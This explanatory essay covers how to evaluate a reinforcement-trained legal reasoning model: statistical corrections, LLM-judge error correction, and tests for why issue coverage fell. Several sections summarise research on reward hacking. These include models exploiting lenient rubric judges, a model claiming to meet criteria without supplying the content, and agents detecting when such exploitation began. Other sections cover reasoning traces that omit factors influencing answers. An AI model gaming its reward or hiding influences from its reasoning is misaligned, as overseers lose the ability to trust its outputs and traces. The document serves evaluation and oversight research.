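When several components are tested, at least one may appear to change by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairwise comparisons at the 5% level. At least one comparison was falsely significant in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. In real results from six models on a general-knowledge benchmark, 5 of 15 differences were significant before the correction and 3 afterwards.

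Holm's method, which Mandujano Reyes also recommends, gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni but misses fewer real changes. With three components, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

Under the assumptions above, the 6-point fall in coverage has a p-value of about 0.0005. The court study's gain in issue correctness, about 4.3 points, would have a p-value of about 0.013 if its standard deviation were also 30. The 16-point gain in correct orders would have a p-value far below 0.001 if a third of the orders switched between right and wrong in either direction. All three changes would pass Holm's test.

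Adding coverage at three depths and three difficulty levels would bring the number of tests to nine. The third-smallest p-value would then have to be below 0.007, so the gain in issue correctness would not be significant unless most of the subgroup results had even smaller p-values. It is better to correct only the main tests and call the rest exploratory. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) did this in a study of chatbot answers, though with a more lenient correction that limits the share of false discoveries. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* similarly says that researchers who want to draw conclusions about individual components must choose their correction in advance.

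The total needs no correction if it is the one primary outcome, but a significant total doesn't support a claim about any particular component.

A nonsignificant change in coverage does not show that coverage stayed the same. To claim that it did, an evaluator should decide beforehand how large a fall would be acceptable, then check that the confidence interval excludes any larger fall. If the limit is 2 points and the standard error is 1.7, even a measured change of zero isn't enough, because the interval extends to −3.4.

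### Correcting for judge errors

If the judge is too lenient, an evaluator can correct the coverage figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula based on two error rates. Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of truly raised issues that it marks as raised. Let $f$ be its false-positive rate, the share of missing issues that it marks as raised. If the judge reports coverage of $p$, the true coverage is

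$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose that human checks show a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 20%. Measured coverage of 60% then implies true coverage of 0.40/0.75 = 53.3%, and measured coverage of 54% implies 45.3%. The true fall is therefore 8 points, compared with a measured fall of 6. The interval widens in the same proportion, to about −12.5 to −3.5, before allowing for uncertainty in the error rates.

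This correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models. If the trained model wrote more precisely, the judge might give it less undeserved credit. With a false-positive rate of 12% for the trained model, its true coverage would be 50.6%, a fall of only 2.7 points. At 7%, there would be no fall. A rate of 25% would instead imply a fall of about 12 points.

In the court study, the test judge's error rates on responses from the off-the-shelf models can't be used to correct the published fall in coverage. Measured against one group of lawyers' judgments, the judge had a sensitivity of about 95% and a false-positive rate of about 55% on those responses. Applying these rates to the trained model gives a true coverage of about −3%, which is impossible. Either the judge had a lower false-positive rate on the trained model's responses, or the sample of 44 cases was unrepresentative.

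*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can rank the models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, one model was truly 4.8 points more accurate than another. The judge's uncorrected scores put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading the better model. Its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.09 for that model and 0.38 for the other. Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity for each model, along with the difference between the two values.

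An alternative called PPI++ did better. It starts from human labels on each model's own responses and uses the judge's scores to make the estimate more precise, so a poor judge distorts the result less. It correctly identified the better model in the biology test, but its estimate of the difference, 14.9 points, was too high.

Whichever method the evaluator uses, people should label responses from both the untrained and the trained model without knowing which model wrote each one. With about 200 labeled issues per model, half of them truly raised, the corrected 8-point fall would have a standard error of roughly 4.9 points, so its confidence interval would include zero. With 800 issues per model, the standard error would be about 3.2 points and the interval would be −14 to −2. Both estimates treat the labeled issues as independent, so the real intervals would be somewhat wider.

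These labels aren't very expensive. Lee and colleagues paid their lawyers about $187 an hour, and the two groups took 12.78 hours in total to label 300 issues each, which comes to about $4 per label. Labeling 800 issues for each of two models would therefore cost about $6,400.

Judge errors distort the issue-by-issue table more than the averages. Suppose neither model raises an issue, the judge has a 20% false-positive rate, and its errors on the two responses are independent. The issue will then seem to disappear 16% of the time and to appear another 16% of the time. These errors largely cancel out in average coverage, but each one puts an issue in the wrong cell. The control table contains similar errors, which is another reason to compare the trained model's table with it. For the cells that matter most, such as correctly decided issues that disappeared, someone should read a sample of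 the responses to check that the issues are gone.

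## Finding the cause of a fall in coverage

Even an accurately measured fall in coverage can have little to do with what the model is rewarded for. The table lists five possible causes of the fall in the court study, and more than one could contribute.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The reward favors omission | The model drops issues it often gets wrong, and coverage changes when the reward does | Retrain with different weights |
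| Responses became shorter | The model drops easy and hard issues alike, and coverage is unchanged at equal length | Compare responses of equal length |
| The training judge is more lenient than the test judge | Only the test judge finds a fall | Score every checkpoint with both judges |
| Chance | Coverage does not fall consistently in other runs | Retrain with new random seeds |
| The model considers issues without writing them down | Changing a fact that matters only to an unmentioned issue still changes the order | Edit the facts and compare the orders |

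Nobody appears to have run these tests on the court model, so every application to it below is a proposal, though researchers have tried some of the methods on other models. The first step is to rule out chance, and about five runs might be enough for that, as estimated earlier.

### Comparing the training judge with a stricter one

A lenient training judge can lower coverage even if omitting an issue never raises the reward. If the judge gives credit for a vague remark, the model can cut its analysis of an issue down to that remark without losing reward. A stricter test judge would then find a fall in coverage that never showed up in the training reward.

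It is unclear whether the training judge or the test judge was more lenient in the court study. Lee and colleagues found that smaller models tended to judge more strictly than larger ones from the same family, but they did not compare the leniency of these two judges.

In medicine, two judges' scores can diverge widely. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same responses to a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%.

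If two judges' scores move in opposite directions, at least one judge's error rates must have changed as the model's writing changed. By the correction formula given earlier, a judge with sensitivity $s$ and false-positive rate $f$ measures true coverage of $\theta$ as $f+(s-f)\theta$. When $s$ and $f$ are fixed and $s$ is greater than $f$, this score moves in the same direction as $\theta$, so both judges' scores would rise or fall together.

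For about 40% of all criteria, the training judge gave credit and the stronger judge did not. The reverse happened for at most 3.1%. The stronger judge could be the one that was wrong, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which suggests that the training judge was wrong.

Their remedy is to score each training step on a random subset of the criteria, so that the model can't earn points from the same shortcut every time. With about half of the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science, with one run per condition. The method mainly targets generic criteria that recur across prompts, such as "well-organized". It may help less with legal issues, which differ from case to case, and it would not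 change the 5 points for the court order.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues look only at credit that the model has just gained. At each checkpoint, they take the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three judges on a stronger panel reject:

$$E=\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

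Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Both are 0 otherwise.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (strong) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

Larger models had the same problem. With the weak judge in medicine, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

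The rate can rise even when the number of false credits stays the same. If a model gains 20 false credits and 31 genuine ones, the rate is 39%. If it later gains 20 false credits but only 11 genuine ones, because it has little left to learn, the rate rises to 65%. Anyone who reports the rate should therefore publish both counts.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 false credits by type. In 36%, the response met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge credited content the response didn't state, and in 29% it accepted too loose a match. Crediting unstated content is the most worrying error for issue coverage, because a model can stop discussing an issue and still get the points for it.

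The exploitation rate can't detect omissions directly, since it covers only criteria that gain credit. For the court model, a designer could compute the reverse by taking the issues that lose the test judge's credit between two checkpoints and finding the share that keep the training judge's credit. If the share is 80%, a lenient training judge probably explains much of the fall. If it is close to zero, the model gave up coverage points during training. Judges also disagree at random, so the designer should compare the result with the same share for two sets of responses from the untrained model.

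Changing the judge's instructions is sometimes enough to find the cause. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that one model had learned to claim that its answers met the rubric without supplying the content. They had the same judge regrade the suspicious responses, with an added instruction not to give credit for such claims alone. The model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the score of a model with different preparatory training barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889.

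In their main evaluation, the researchers also required the judge to quote the text that supported each content criterion, and they checked the quotations against the response. A judge grading responses about court cases could be required to quote the sentence that raises each issue.

### A signal from the model's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt and sample ten responses to each question. They then calculate how likely the model is to write those responses with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

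$$\Delta=\text{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, because the model wrote the responses with the rubric in its prompt. If $\ell$ averages −0.6 with the rubric and −1.0 without it, the gap is −0.4. As the model learns to write such responses without the rubric, the gap moves toward zero.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the stronger panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, both the gap and the panel's score stopped improving partway through training, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. A designer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training.

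Longer responses don't seem to explain the result. In medicine, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one, but the gap kept closing only under the strong judge.

For the court model, the designer would put the list of issues in the prompt. If the gap widened while the training reward rose, the model would be moving away from the responses it writes when it has the full list, but the designer still wouldn't know why. Because the average covers every token, a change in style could hide the loss of an issue unless the designer averaged over only the passages that raise issues.

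### Finding when the change began

An omission is easier to spot by comparing checkpoints than by reading a single response, which can be fluent and still lack an issue that the model used to raise. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving the judge a known bias, a bonus added to its score for a feature unrelated to quality, such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

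An AI agent then examined the training logs without knowing about the bonus. It could choose which checkpoints to compare and run its own analyses. It found the start of the change in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that looked at 16 fixed checkpoints one at a time missed three of the six, even when they had access to the reward. Comparing only the beginning and end of a run isn't enough either. In one exploratory test, an agent that did little more than this placed the start at step 631 instead of around step 116.

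These detectors looked for things the model had added, so they might be worse at finding omissions. In the experiment, features that often appeared in good answers early in training tended to spread sooner. If omission works the same way, the issues whose absence from the untrained model's responses most often goes with a correct order should disappear first.

### Comparing responses of equal length

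A limit of 4,096 tokens and a 5-point deduction for repetition or switching languages both gave the court model an incentive to avoid long responses. Lee and colleagues do not report response lengths, so it is unclear whether responses became shorter. Responses can also lose issues by growing too long, because they are cut off at the limit. Late in Yang and colleagues' science run, every response reached the length limit. Widespread cutoffs seem unlikely in the court study, because the order normally comes at the end of a response and the trained model got more orders right.

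The deduction for degenerate text would have to be common to explain the fall by itself. It lowers the score as much as a wrong order does. In a case with seven issues, it therefore outweighs the points for raising an average issue only if discussing that issue increases the risk of degenerate text by more than 10.5 percentage points. If every issue added that much risk, a response discussing four issues would be degenerate 36% of the time, which should be obvious in the training logs. For issues that the model is certain to decide wrongly, the figures are 5.7 points and 21%.

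A first check is how coverage varies with length among the untrained model's responses to the same case. Suppose that responses 100 tokens shorter discuss 0.1 fewer issues on average, and that training shortens responses by 300 tokens. Length could then account for 0.3 of the roughly 0.4 issues lost per case. But the model might write less because it has dropped issues, in which case length would not explain the loss.

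The designer should therefore also control the length of responses. Both models could answer each case once in about 800 tokens and once in about 1,600, and the designer would keep only responses within 10% of the target. If both models raised the same number of issues at each length, shorter responses would probably explain the fall in coverage. If the trained model still raised fewer issues in the same space, brevity alone would not explain the fall.

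Asking a model for a certain length is better than forcing it to write that much. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a study of factors that models leave out of their reasoning, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) warn that forcing a model to keep writing may push it outside the kind of text it was trained on.

### Retraining with several coverage weights

To test whether coverage changes with the reward for it, a designer could give coverage 0, 2, 4 or 7 points, keep the other components the same, and train three models at each weight. The twelve runs would take about three weeks on the court study's hardware. If runs at the same weight vary by about 4 percentage points, coverage would have to rise by about 7 percentage points between the lowest and highest weights for the trend to be statistically significant.

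The designer should score coverage with both judges. If coverage increases with the weight only in the training judge's scores, the model is probably learning to satisfy that judge with superficial mentions of issues.

A rise in coverage wouldn't prove that the original reward caused the fall, because giving more points for coverage could raise it whatever had lowered it before. Two more versions of the reward would help, one with no points for the order and one without the deduction for degenerate text. If coverage fell under the original reward but rose when the order earned no points, the incentive to omit issues would come from the order. If removing the deduction stopped the fall, the model was probably avoiding long responses.

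A weak response to changes in the weights wouldn't rule out an incentive either, because larger rewards don't always make a behavior spread faster. Wang, Hao and colleagues tried bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, and with each one a formatting habit took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses.

### Asking for the issues directly

A model that stops raising an issue may no longer recognize it, or may have stopped writing about it. To find out which, a designer can ask both the untrained and the trained model to list the issues in each case without deciding them. Suppose the untrained model raises 60% of the issues in a normal response and lists 75% when asked. If the trained model raises 54% but still lists 75%, its writing habits have changed. If it lists only 66%, it has probably lost some ability to identify issues.

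Training could also have made the model's lists shorter, so the designer should ask both models for the same number of issues, perhaps ten. The request must not name any issues, because recognizing an issue is much easier than thinking of it.

The medical results show how large the difference between ability and habit can be. Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained model scored 0.75 with the stronger panel when the rubric was in its prompt, higher than the models scored without the rubric at any point in training. During training with the weak judge, the score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, so the model kept its ability to follow the criteria. But the rubric supplied much of the content, so this doesn't show that the model could have come up with the criteria itself.

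The result also helps determine the remedy. If only the habit changed, asking the model to list the issues before it analyzes the case might restore coverage without retraining.

### Testing for issues the model considered but did not write down

Gemma-3-4B's response contains all the reasoning it writes, so an issue it doesn't mention can affect the order only through the model's internal computation. Changing a fact relevant to that issue can reveal such an effect.

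In the contractor's case, Korean law gives a creditor one year to sue after learning of the harmful agreement. Suppose the model's response never mentions this limit. The designer could change the dates so that the contractor sued too late, leave everything else the same, and sample eight responses to each version:

- If the model now dismisses the claim but still doesn't mention the limit, it is using the issue without saying so.
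- If it dismisses the claim and explains that the contractor sued too late, it probably mentions the limit only when the limit matters. The original omission was then fairly harmless.
- If it still rules for the contractor, there is no sign that it considered the limit at all.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates this kind of test. A language model suggests factors that might influence a decision, the system varies them in the input, and statistical tests identify those that change the decision without appearing in the reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how to find where such a factor acts by having the model rewrite its response from different points. In the contractor's case, this could show whether the changed dates influence the analysis from the start or only the final order.

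### What a narrower trace means for oversight

Someone supervising a model reads its reasoning trace to find out what determined the answer and what the model may have overlooked. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes three properties of a trace. A trace is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it captures all the information in the prompt that is relevant to the answer, and necessary if the model uses it. A trace that discusses one failed condition can be sufficient to dismiss the insurance claim but incomplete if another condition also influenced the model.

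A model's reasoning can omit factors that influenced its answer. Zaman and Srivastava added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning left it out at least 80% of the time. *Biases in the Blind Spot* found that gender and race influenced models' hiring decisions without appearing in their reasoning. A court model could similarly favor banks over borrowers, and a reader would have fewer chances to notice if its trace covered fewer issues.

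*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between how faithfully a trace reflects the model's reasoning and whether the answer is right. The court model's gain in correct orders is therefore little evidence that its traces became more faithful.

How much a model relies on its written reasoning also depends on the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from the reasoning of OpenAI's o4-mini. This changed the answer 74–88% of the time on five tasks, but only 24% of the time on medical exam questions. It is unclear which result to expect for a court case.

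The argument for treating omissions as harmless is that no readable explanation can include everything that influenced an answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue that many traces that other researchers call unfaithful are merely incomplete. When they sampled 16 responses in which Gemma-3-4B, the model that Lee and colleagues trained, had followed the professor's hint, at least one mentioned it close to 90% of the time. But the figure stayed below 50% for the other two models, and more samples made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or formatting. Zaman and Srivastava also found that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer partly through the written reasoning, so a reader may still see some of its effect.

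*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) suggests that a trace should include any factor a reader would need to predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. By this standard, leaving out the time limit is harmless if changing the dates would not affect the model's order. The omission matters if changing the dates would reverse the order and nothing in the trace would lead a lawyer to expect that.

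An omitted issue also differs from a hidden hint, because the model may never have considered the issue. The trace would then accurately record narrow reasoning, but the model could still have overlooked the point that decides the case. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work on a related problem, in which models seemed faithful but were hard to monitor because their reasoning left out key factors.

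A supervisor can recover some missing issues by sampling several responses and combining the issues they raise. If the model raises an issue in 20% of its responses, the issue has a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of 16 responses. An issue that the model never raises will still be missing, so a lawyer can't infer from its absence that the model considered it and found it unimportant.
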